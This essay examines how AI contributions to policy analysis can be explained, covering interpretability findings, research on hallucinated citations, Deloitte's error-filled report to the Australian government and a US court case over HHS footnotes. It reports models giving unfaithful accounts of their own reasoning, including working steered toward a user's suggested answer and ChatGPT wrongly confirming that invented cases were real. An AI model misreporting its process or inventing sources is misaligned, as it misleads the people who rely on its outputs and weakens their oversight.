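# Explaining AI contributions to policy analysis and research findings

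## What it can mean to explain an AI contribution

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, code or images in response to a prompt. Civil servants, consultants and researchers now use them, mostly in the form of large language models, to draft reports, sort public comments, review literature and look for proofs. People who have to rely on the results may reasonably ask for an explanation. But "explanation" can mean several things, and an author can give a full explanation of one kind while omitting the kind the reader needs.

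Take an invented case. A government briefing on a job-training programme contains the sentence "The scheme cut long-term unemployment by 4%." An official drafted the briefing with a language model. An adviser who must recommend whether to renew the scheme stops at the sentence and wants it explained. She could be after any of these:

| Explanation | The adviser's question | An answer in this case |
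| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance record | Which tool did which task, on what input, and who checked it? | The official gave the model three evaluation reports and asked for a one-page summary. A colleague compared each figure with the reports. |
| Justification | What evidence supports the claim? | An evaluation followed participants and similar non-participants for a year and found 4% fewer long-term unemployed among the participants. |
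| Causal explanation | What made the model output this sentence and not another? | The figure stood in the first report's summary, and the prompt asked for "headline benefits". |
| Accountability | Who answers for the claim if it is wrong? | The head of the unit, who signed the briefing and must correct it. |

A bare disclosure, which states only that the official used AI and for what, is the least detailed kind of provenance record. Documentation standards, which are published rules on what to record about an AI system or its use, specify more detailed records.

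None of the four kinds of explanation guarantees the others. The official may keep a perfect log of prompts and checks for a sentence that rests on a badly designed evaluation. The evaluation may be excellent even though nobody recorded that a model selected it and nobody signed the briefing. A causal explanation can even undermine the claim it explains. If engineers establish that the model output "4%" because the prompt mentioned the scheme's *target* of 4%, the adviser knows why the sentence exists and also that nothing supports it. The head of the unit can sign the briefing, take the blame and resign over it without being able to say where the figure came from.

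### How a language model writes, and what a request for reasons produces

Nobody programs a language model with facts about job schemes. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and during training the model's internal numbers shift until it predicts that text well. Writing is then a loop:

1. The model takes in all the text so far, including the prompt and any documents the user pasted in, as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words).
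2. It computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The software picks one token, usually from among the most probable, and adds it to the text.
4. The loop starts again with the longer text.

The tokens "4", "10" and "a" each have some probability of following "The scheme cut long-term unemployment by". If the prompt includes an evaluation report, the report's figure will usually be much more probable than the alternatives. Without a report, step 2 still produces probabilities and step 3 can still produce a number.

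A model can plan ahead within this loop. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, wrote a rhyming couplet. An internal representation of the final word, "rabbit", was active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead. Each pass through the loop therefore involves a good deal of processing that is hidden from readers, who see only the tokens.

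Now suppose the adviser types "Why 4%?" The model runs the same loop on a text that includes the sentence and her question, and outputs tokens that suitably follow. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that an account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the values it computed along the way. The second run has no such information to draw on, he argues, so it only generates more text in the form of a justification. He concludes that this text could not reflect the mechanism even in principle. That seems a little too strong, since the same network is processing much of the same text again. A later answer might pick up something of what drove the earlier one, though nothing in the procedure guarantees that the explanation will match the mechanism.

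The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes the technical work behind its summary, describes a case in which a model's explanation didn't match its computation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59, and it answered 95. They traced two parallel paths that combined to produce this answer. One estimated that the sum was about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers think the model learned to explain by imitating explanations in human text and learned to add separately, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

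This kind of tracing comes closest to a true causal explanation, but the adviser cannot get a trace for her briefing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Why models produce references to works that do not exist

The adviser may settle for asking the model for its sources. Here the loop has a particular weakness, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse mathematically. They compare two tasks: generating a true statement, and merely sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

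error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and training has gone normally. So wherever a model cannot tell true from false, it will also generate falsehoods, and at about double the rate.

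Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can get them only from its training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in that text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, when it learns from the text. The form of a reference (surnames, year, title, journal, volume) is as regular as spelling. But which title belongs to which author is arbitrary, and for an obscure evaluation of a job scheme, the training text may contain the answer once or never. A model is therefore prone to produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles with three different universities and years, and none of the titles or years was correct.

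Later training reduces such errors but doesn't remove them, and Kalai and colleagues attribute those that remain to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns, on average, a tenth of a point more than admitting uncertainty.

The Transformer Circuits Thread traces the failure to features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that lead to "I cannot answer" is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers weakened the familiar-name features, the refusal came back. *BibTeX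 Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted details. The Karpathy answer is of the second kind, since the paper exists and only the author is wrong, so the adviser has to check a reference's details as well as whether its title turns up in a search.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references without web search and could not verify between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references, depending on the model. These figures are on the high side for a current system with search, because most of the models were small or older and a web check of 75 unverified references found that eight were real. None of the models produced a formal citation in the 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for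 one.

Authors do check their references, though evidently not enough. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They treated the share they could not match before language models came into wide use as ordinary error, and counted the rise since then as invented references. By August 2025 the excess had reached 1.91% of references on SSRN, a repository of working papers in social science and law, and 0.27% in a sample of peer-reviewed journal articles. Extending the trend to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied. The method cannot identify which individual references are false, but it does show that many otherwise normal papers contain a few each, so readers cannot avoid them by skipping papers that look bad.

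She also can't protect herself by asking the model. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in the standard legal databases.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

That reply was convincing but had no connection with any database. Researchers distinguish between *plausible* and *faithful* explanations, usually taking the terms from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* traces talk of "faithful" explanation back to 1985. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output.

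Suppose the answer to "Why 4%?" is that the figure comes from the most rigorous of the three evaluations. This explanation is plausible, and that evaluation may even be the most rigorous, but the explanation is faithful only if the model chose the figure because of that rigour. If the model would have output the figure from whichever report came first in the prompt, the explanation is unfaithful. The faithful explanation would be that the report came first, which the adviser would find absurd.

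Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people reading an explanation can judge its plausibility but not its faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and they imagine a judge who reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a gap, and it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

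It matters whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, studied both orders. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, and is a post-hoc rationale that may or may not identify the real causes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses such free-text rationales alongside the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. By step 1 of the loop, that reasoning is part of the input from which the model computes the answer, so it can at least be a cause, and on hard problems it often makes the answer more accurate.

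A model's written reasoning can still misrepresent how it reached its answer. In the Anthropic study, when Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the computation the researchers traced. When it needed the cosine of 23423, which it could not work out, and a user had suggested a final answer, the researchers traced its intermediate steps back to that suggestion. Both sets of steps looked like ordinary working. Telling them apart requires either tracing the computation or changing the input and comparing the stated reasons with the effect.

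One response is to drop the requirement that a model's self-explanations be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people assess a self-explanation as an argument, regardless of what produced it. If the model outputs "see the year-long evaluation", the adviser can read the evaluation. But the paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with this proposal. If the adviser has read the evaluation and found it sound, it is hard to see how the explanation's unfaithfulness has harmed her.

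### How a claim arose and what supports it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a claim, from the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. An idea that came in a dream, for example, can still pass every test. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) traces the distinction to Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper.

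Duede's example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic one, its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and its predictions were correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then found that the predictions depended most on three geometric quantities, and formed a conjecture about them. A conjecture needs a proof, and the strength of that proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so people can accept the theorem without understanding the network.

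If this is true in general, only the justification matters. If the evaluation supports the 4%, the adviser can ignore how the sentence came about. Sarkar makes a similar point about a tool that writes spreadsheet formulas, saying that users need to know what the formula does far more than how the model came up with it.

The opposing view is that causes matter wherever the reader cannot check the conclusion independently, and Duede accepts much of it. Suppose the example had no evaluation, and the official instead gave the model 10,000 case files, asked for the scheme's effect, and got the output 4%. That output would be the finding, supported only by the opaque process that produced it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whom Duede quotes as an opponent, goes further, arguing that scientists, model builders and the public all need transparency.

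A reader who looks only at the justification offered can miss what the model left out. Suppose one of the three evaluations found a 4% cut and the other two found no effect. The model's sentence reporting the cut has a justification and matches its source, but it misleads the adviser because it omits the other two evaluations. She will discover this only by learning why the model used that report or by reading all three herself.

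However, people rely on human experts every day without knowing what their neurons were doing. A track record might justify relying on a model in the same way. Evaluators could run it on case files from schemes whose effect a careful study has already established, and see how close it comes. Duede thinks that past accuracy raises confidence but falls short of what most sciences demand. Whether a policy briefing has to meet the standard of a science probably depends on who is reading it. An economist with the evaluation's data can test the 4% figure regardless of what wrote it, but the adviser, who has only the briefing and an afternoon to read it, can't.

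## The Deloitte report to the Australian government

In July 2025 the Australian government was in much the same position as the adviser. It had paid for a long report on one of its welfare systems, the Targeted Compliance Framework, and had to decide how far to rely on it.

The framework is a set of rules and software that penalises people on income support who miss their job-search obligations. The software gives them demerit points and can suspend or cancel their payments, mostly without a human decision. About 640,000 people a month had such obligations in late 2024. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had found faults in the software that wrongly affected 1,326 people, and in December 2024 it hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system followed the law. In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte concluded that it could not confirm this, mainly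 because nobody could trace the software's rules back to legislation.

A welfare academic noticed that several works cited in the footnotes did not seem to exist, and on 22 August a journalist asked the department about them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) and the Department of Finance (2025), which oversees government purchasing, released much of the later correspondence under freedom-of-information law.

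### One agreed use of AI and two later ones

Deloitte had discussed AI with the department during the review. It wrote a proposal covering the tools, the risks and how it would reduce them. After an internal assessment, the department agreed to one use of AI, analysing the system's code with a set of tools built on an OpenAI model, which the department licensed and ran in its own cloud account.

The errors came from a separate use of generative AI. In a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist at the end of the review, for two tasks that it called "publishing related". MyAssist is an in-house Deloitte platform that runs OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

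1. The team pasted in a summary of a court case, brought by Deanna Amato against the Commonwealth, and asked for a shorter one.
2. The team pasted in the full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked the tool to complete the citations in line with a style guide.

This is a better provenance record than most, since Deloitte named the tools, the tasks and the inputs. But it doesn't explain how books that don't exist got into the footnotes if the model had the full list of sources. Perhaps the list already contained them, or perhaps the model departed from the list when the team asked it to "complete" citations, a kind of request that leads models to fill in a standard format with invented details. It also doesn't explain how quotations were added to the court summary, since shortening a text shouldn't add any. Deloitte could settle both points by publishing the prompts, inputs and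 outputs, none of which are in the letter. The letter also doesn't specify which tool produced which error.

### The false references

Deloitte had cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* in six footnotes, each with a different page range, and attributed it to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she never wrote it. She also didn't write a second book that Deloitte attributed to her, although she had published one with a similar title in 2017. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system also appears to be invented, although Deloitte gave volume, issue and page numbers for it.

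The case of Terry Carney, a scholar of welfare law, is different because he did publish an article in the journal and issue that Deloitte cited, though Deloitte got the title wrong. Deloitte used the article to support a recommendation that the department build its software from modular parts, whereas the journalist's enquiry described the article as arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic" and misguided. It replied that Carney objects to rigid systems that treat everyone alike, and that modular software would make individual treatment easier. This is a reasonable argument for modular software, but it is Deloitte's own, and a reader who followed the footnote would expect to find Carney's argument.

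The worst error was in the body of the report. A second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) contains a further enquiry from 27 August about the Amato case, which concerned Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that raised welfare debts automatically and unlawfully. Deloitte quoted two sentences on the burden of proof from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but neither the sentences nor the paragraphs exist. Deloitte also misspelt the judge's name and gave the case a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration dispute. The real document consists of orders that both sides had agreed to, with short notes, but the invented passage made it look as though the judge had laid down a general rule.

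After the first enquiry, someone in the department checked the footnotes and recorded the results in a table. The checker could not find ten works cited in the final report, in addition to those the journalist had named. This doesn't prove that the works don't exist, and at least one seems to be a real source cited with the wrong details. Deloitte had cited a speech on administrative decision-making by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" at an Australian forum on 15 September 2014. The corrected report instead cites a speech by Justice Melissa Perry, with a different title, at a conference in Cambridge on the same day.

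The checker also missed errors. One footnote placed an article by Carney in the *Monash University Law Review* and another placed the same title in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*, but the checker marked both as accurate. Two web addresses, one of which the checker also passed, ended in fragments such as "+2" and "+10" attached to the name of a site. These look like the source labels that ChatGPT adds to answers based on a web search. If they are, the model was retrieving sources as well as formatting them, which would be a third use that Deloitte did not describe.

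### How Deloitte's explanation changed

Over eight weeks Deloitte gave four accounts of what had gone wrong.

| Date in 2025 | Recipient | Deloitte's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 August | The department | Some footnotes and reference-list entries contain errors, which do not affect the substance. AI is not mentioned. |
| 2 September | Department of Finance | Generative AI tools produced inaccurate citations. Staff reviewed the output and missed some errors. The department knows the cause. |
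| 26 September | The department | Deloitte has corrected the citations and the Amato summary. The methodology now records the agreed AI tool. The two later uses are not mentioned. |
| 14 October | The department's secretary | Deloitte did not follow appropriate review and oversight processes. |

Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the quotation on page 58, which was also invented. In a statement it had drafted for the press on 22 August, the firm went further and claimed that the content of each article it referenced was accurate. It attributed the problem to "a few titles" that did not fully match their sources. The claim about content could not be true, because the report cited articles that did not exist.

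Deloitte first properly explained the cause of the errors in its second account, which it sent to a different department, Finance. It also told Finance that it had informed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations of "the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this on 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte staff had apologised at once but had described the problem as poorly transcribed citations and had never attributed it to generative AI. She asked the firm to correct the record with Finance in writing. Deloitte later accepted that it had not initially told her department about the AI.

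So for at least eleven days the client had a plausible but wrong explanation. Bad transcription would suggest that the sources were real and that the references could be fixed by copying them again more carefully. The true cause meant that any reference in the report might be invented, so someone had to look up all of them.

The second and fourth accounts are also hard to reconcile. On 2 September Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its training and policies. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the chief executive, Joanne Gorton, took responsibility for the firm's failure to follow appropriate review processes. Perhaps staff reviewed the output less thoroughly than the policy required. Whether they followed the policy matters to anyone who hires the firm again, because it determines whether Deloitte needs a better policy or better supervision.

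### What the corrected report discloses

Deloitte sent the department a corrected version on 26 September, and the department published it on 3 October. The news site Region pointed out that this was the Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. In a note near the front of the new version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), Deloitte listed corrections to citations, an amended summary of the Amato case and edits for clarity, but gave no cause for the errors.

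In a table of methods on page 48, Deloitte disclosed that its technical team had used a tool based on GPT-4o, licensed and hosted by the department, while assessing whether the system's code could be mapped to its requirements. This was the agreed use, and it caused no known error. Neither this note nor the methodology mentions the two uses that did cause errors, which were shortening the court summary and completing citations, and neither names MyAssist or ChatGPT.

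Anyone who reads only the corrected report would probably infer that the code-analysis tool had invented the references, but Deloitte told Finance that it hadn't. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a press account, described the new sentence in the methodology as a "concession" about AI in an error-filled report.

The public notice from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was no more informative. On an earlier version of the department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), officials described the update as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. They did not mention AI or the rewritten court summary, although they already had Deloitte's letters about both.

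The corrected report still contained errors. The original had correctly cited *Nudge*, a well-known book on behavioural economics from Yale University Press, but the corrected version cites it as an article in a "Special Science Journal". It also dates the proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001. These errors are small, but Deloitte made them during what it called a comprehensive independent review under its own Chief Risk Officer. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the current version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

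### Whether the errors affected the findings

Deloitte has maintained throughout that the errors made no difference to its findings and recommendations. For the findings about the software, this is probably right. Deloitte based them on interviews with officials, internal documents and the code itself, and listed the interviews and documents behind each one in an appendix. For instance, it ran a coverage report on the code and found that automated tests covered less than half of one central component. That result doesn't depend on whether any book by Crawford is real. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's separate investigation, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, provides some outside support. It found that the government had cancelled payments unlawfully under one provision of the social security law.

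Other parts of the report depend more on the literature. Deloitte judged the framework's design against theories of regulation and against welfare systems abroad, and readers took those judgements seriously. Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, singled out the international comparison. That comparison cited an article on welfare reform in Sweden, which was one of the ten works that the department's checker could not find. The checker found the sources for Denmark and the Netherlands, so the comparison still has some support, but readers had to rely on Deloitte's word for what it said about Sweden.

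Deloitte's critics object mainly to how it repaired the footnotes. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025), academics asked how text generated by AI could be justified after the fact by irrelevant citations. A source found afterwards can still justify a sentence, whatever the sentence's origin. But the source has to support it, and the released letters give several reasons for doubt:

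- Deloitte replaced the six references to Crawford's non-existent book, with their six page ranges, by one and the same book chapter, with no page numbers.
- For Crawford's other non-existent book, the department's checker suggested her real book of 2017, while Deloitte substituted a collection of essays from 2020. If the original footnote had been a miscopied title, there would have been one right answer.
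- In place of Adams's article on social security, Deloitte proposed her article on the structure of the information commissioner's office. It introduced this with "Cf", which in Australian legal citation marks a source that offers a contrast. It also added an article on regulation by two other authors.
- Deloitte stated that it based the report on work completed by 4 July 2025, but in the corrected version it cites a government web page dated 2 September 2025.

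This suggests that in some places Deloitte kept a sentence and then looked for a source to support it, though it doesn't show that any particular sentence is false. The same pattern appears in a shorter companion document, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). The second footnote in the original version cited Crawford's non-existent book. The revised version, also from 2025, keeps the same sentence with a different footnote.

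To verify that the findings were unaffected, a reader would need to see what had changed and, for each replaced citation, the passage in the new source that supports the sentence. On 26 September, Deloitte emailed the department a copy with every revision marked, under the heading "Not for distribution". The department's table of citation checks records whether each source exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the claim. Rishniw had asked Deloitte for a publishable statement of how it had verified the references. In its reply, Deloitte explained who had directed the review and what it had changed, but not how anyone had checked a citation.

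The agreed AI tool deserves at least as much scrutiny as the footnotes, though it has received much less. Deloitte's central finding was that the software's rules could not be traced to the law. To support this, the firm compared 368 rules with the code and judged that the system fully met 83, partially met 192 and did not meet 62. It found no evidence either way for the other 31. Deloitte called the comparison manual and acknowledged that it was partly subjective, but its AI disclosure appears under the task of mapping code to requirements. Deloitte did not explain whether the model's output fed into the 368 judgements, how often the model misread the code, or what the reviewers changed. If the model misclassified a few dozen rules, that would affect the findings more than all the false footnotes combined. There is no sign that it did, but readers cannot tell from the report.

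Meanwhile, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy group, had already cited the review in a press release, *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, to argue for scrapping the framework. It relied on the better-supported part of the report, which said Deloitte could not confirm that the system worked lawfully. One of the ten works that the checker could not find was a policy brief attributed to ACOSS.

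### Who answers for the report, and what the contract required

The department held Deloitte partly to account. In her letter of 8 September, Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the contract's final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax (some press reports give a different figure), and Deloitte agreed. She said that the final payment was for a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

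The second ground shows how weak the duty to disclose was. The code analysis had a written proposal and the department's consent. For everything else, Rishniw appealed to a policy Deloitte had set for itself. Finance was also considering whether the affair was a "Significant Event", a category in the government's agreement with its consultants. Deloitte argued that neither the report nor the press coverage could have the kind of material adverse effect the agreement described. In her letter, Rishniw relied on the existing contract terms and did not demand a new one on AI. The existing terms let her recover money once a journalist had exposed the problem.

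A disclosure clause for cases like this one would need to cover any tool that can alter the text, including the footnotes, and require the supplier to keep the prompts and outputs. A clause that covered only AI used for "analysis" or "drafting" would have missed this case because the team regarded the work as formatting. These requirements would be a modest burden for a firm that already runs its own AI platform.

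Disclosure might well have made a difference. On 1 July, three days before the date on the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" that included nine entries for broken links in the footnotes. Most were for stray spaces in web addresses, but three were for links to missing pages. An official who knew that a language model had just completed the citations would have had good reason to check whether the cited works existed.

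There is even less accountability to anyone outside the government. Deloitte wrote in the report that it was solely for the Australian Government's use and that the firm accepted no duty of care to anyone else, which excludes the people whose payments the system suspends. Deloitte also wrote that it had not tried to verify its academic and other sources independently, and it kept this disclaimer in the corrected version. The Deloitte partners' names are blacked out in the released copies of the August and September letters, so Gorton, who signed the apology, is the only person at the firm whom an outsider can identify from them.

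Deloitte soon faced similar allegations in Canada. Fortune (2025) reported in November that a million-dollar health report the firm had produced for Newfoundland and Labrador in May contained fabricated research apparently generated by AI. The provincial government had not yet publicly addressed the matter. As in Australia, the government had bought the report from a contractor and could in principle have used the contract to require the firm to disclose any use of AI.

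Faulty references have also appeared in documents that public bodies issued in their own names, including reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and a South African policy on AI, in which at least 6 of the 67 references were false. South Africa withdrew its policy, whereas the Australian department kept Deloitte's report in use and replaced it twice. Withdrawal is safer if nobody can say which claims relied on the faulty references, but in Australia it would also have removed from public view a largely well-evidenced account of a system that was penalising people unlawfully. A consultant's contract does not cover documents that officials write themselves, so the duty to explain AI's contribution to those has to come from outside procurement.

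## The US health department's citations in court

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946, in effect requires American federal agencies to give sound reasons for their rules and other decisions. People harmed by a decision can ask a federal judge to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In August 2026 a judge in Washington applied the APA to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had supported a new condition for grants by citing articles that its opponents could not find.

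### The duty to give reasons

Much of what this duty means in practice comes from two Supreme Court cases. The first, State Farm (1983), concerned car safety. Regulators had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because they expected carmakers to fit belts that passengers would simply detach. The Court ruled against them, partly because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. It gave four grounds for calling a decision arbitrary, which Judge Christopher Cooper repeats in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), his ruling in the HHS case:

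1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
4. The decision is too implausible to reflect a difference of view or the agency's expertise.

Judges may not set a decision aside merely because they would have decided differently.

The other case is Chenery (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, reasoning that existing court decisions on managers' duties forbade this. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the commission had not relied on at the time. The commission then made the same decision for reasons drawn from its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Courts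 therefore judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it decided. If those reasons fail, the agency can decide again with better ones, but its lawyers can't supply them in court.

American judges call such late reasons "post hoc rationalization", and AI researchers use a similar term for reasons a model writes after its answer. But the legal rule is mainly about timing. A court doesn't normally ask whether the stated reasons were the officials' real reasons, unless a challenger can show they were a pretext. In the terms of the job-training example, the APA requires a justification and an agency that answers for it. It doesn't expressly require a provenance record, so officials can draft their reasons with a language model without having to tell anyone.

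### The grants and the "body literacy" requirement

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in its budget law for 2010 and has funded it ever since. By law, three-quarters of the grant money (Tier 1) must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. The rest (Tier 2) is for developing and testing new ones. For 2026, Congress provided $101 million for the program and, in the same law, another $35 million for abstinence-only education.

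HHS had awarded five-year grants in 2023. In July 2025 it issued a policy notice restricting what those programmes could teach, and in October another judge, Beryl Howell, struck the notice down as vague and unexplained. On 23 June 2026 the department tried again with two "notices of funding opportunity", which invite applications and set the conditions for funding. HHS's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) puts the sums at up to about $63.4 million for Tier 1 and $8.3 million for Tier 2. Three days after publishing the notices, HHS cancelled 53 of the programme's 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

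The new notices required grant recipients to teach abstinence, avoid "normalizing" teenage sex and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health". They also required separate modules on female and male reproductive health, including the drawbacks of suppressing ovulation to treat menstrual problems.

Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a non-profit that promotes sex education, sued on 14 July in a case named after Hennepin County, Minnesota. In their brief, Hennepin County (2026) and the other plaintiffs singled out a factual claim in the notices that girls who receive body literacy education "are much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". Supporting such a claim requires a study that compares the two groups, and HHS had added footnotes citing journal articles.

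### The seven cited articles

Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) has an attached sworn statement by Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. On 4 July a legal assistant had looked for all seven articles that HHS cited across the two notices. She found two with a web search, then looked for the other five on the publisher's site and in the authors' lists of publications.

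| Article as HHS cited it | What the search found |
| --- | --- |
| Hall and others, "Understanding Factors Contributing to Unintended Pregnancy", *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012 | The article is not in that issue or on Hall's CV. |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception", *Contraception*, 2012 | The article is not in that issue. The same authors published one with a similar title in another journal. |
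| Manhart and others, "Sex Partner Concurrency", *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | The article is not in that issue. Manhart published one with nearly the same title in another journal. |
| Klaus, *Abstinence and Teen Fertility Awareness*, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | The institute's online library has nothing by Klaus. |
| Sinai and others, "Fertility Awareness–Based Methods of Family Planning", *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | The article is not in that issue. By elimination, this is the third one for which Talmor reported a similar title elsewhere. |
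| O'Donnell, "Definition of Health Promotion 2.0", *American Journal of Health Promotion*, 2009 | The article exists as cited. |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, "A Pelvic Health Curriculum in School Settings", *Journal of Pediatric and Adolescent Gynecology*, 2017 | The article exists as cited. |

Talmor concluded that two of the seven articles appeared to be "completely made up". These must be the ones by Hall and Klaus. The citations in the Tier 1 notice are less accurate than the total suggests, because HHS cited six of the seven articles there and only O'Donnell's exists as cited.

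There is strong evidence that Hall's article doesn't exist. The journal numbers its pages continuously through the year, and the printed articles in that issue begin at page 388, so none could run from page 1 to page 8, as HHS claimed. The evidence that Klaus's doesn't exist is weaker. HHS cited it as a publication of an anti-abortion organisation. The assistant searched the organisation's online library and PubMed, a database of medical articles, but a pamphlet from 2004 could exist without appearing in either.

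The most revealing error is in the title of Manhart's article, which HHS ended with "Among Adolescents" instead of "Among Urban 18-39-Year-Olds". The wrong ending makes a study of adults look like evidence about teenagers, so correcting the journal and the year wouldn't be enough to fix the footnote. The article is also about people who have more than one sexual partner over the same period, and it's hard to see how that would show that girls who understand their bodies abstain for longer. The plaintiffs argued more generally that even if HHS had meant the real articles with similar titles, those would not support its claims.

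A reference can also lead to a real article that doesn't support the claim. The article by Hebert-Beirne and colleagues exists, but judging by its title, it measured what girls know about pelvic health, not whether they have sex.

Talmor disclosed that she relied on an assistant's searches. She described the assistant's experience and listed the date, the websites and the order of the steps, so HHS could have repeated the searches. The plaintiffs thus provided a better record of how they checked the footnotes than HHS had of where the footnotes came from.

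### What the judge said about AI

Judge Cooper discussed the citations on page 46 of a 61-page opinion, in its only passage about AI. He wrote that HHS had "(remarkably)" referred to studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He then cited Talmor's statement.

The judge did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. He also did not ask which tool they might have used, who wrote the footnotes or whether anyone checked them, and his opinion records no explanation from the department. It would therefore be wrong to report that a court found that HHS wrote its notices with AI, or that it struck them down for that reason.

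The remark is a reasonable inference, because language models are prone to these faults and honest slips seem unlikely to explain five bad references out of seven. But an official might have copied the references from an advocacy group's leaflet, so a model could have invented them without anyone at HHS using one. People also invented references before language models existed.

The case may yet produce better evidence. When a court reviews an agency's decision in full, it uses the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it made the decision. Judge Cooper didn't have a complete record because the plaintiffs had asked for an urgent order. If the case continues, HHS will normally have to produce one, and it can't include any cited article that doesn't exist. The record might still not show who wrote the footnotes, since agencies usually leave out their internal drafts.

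### What the ruling rested on

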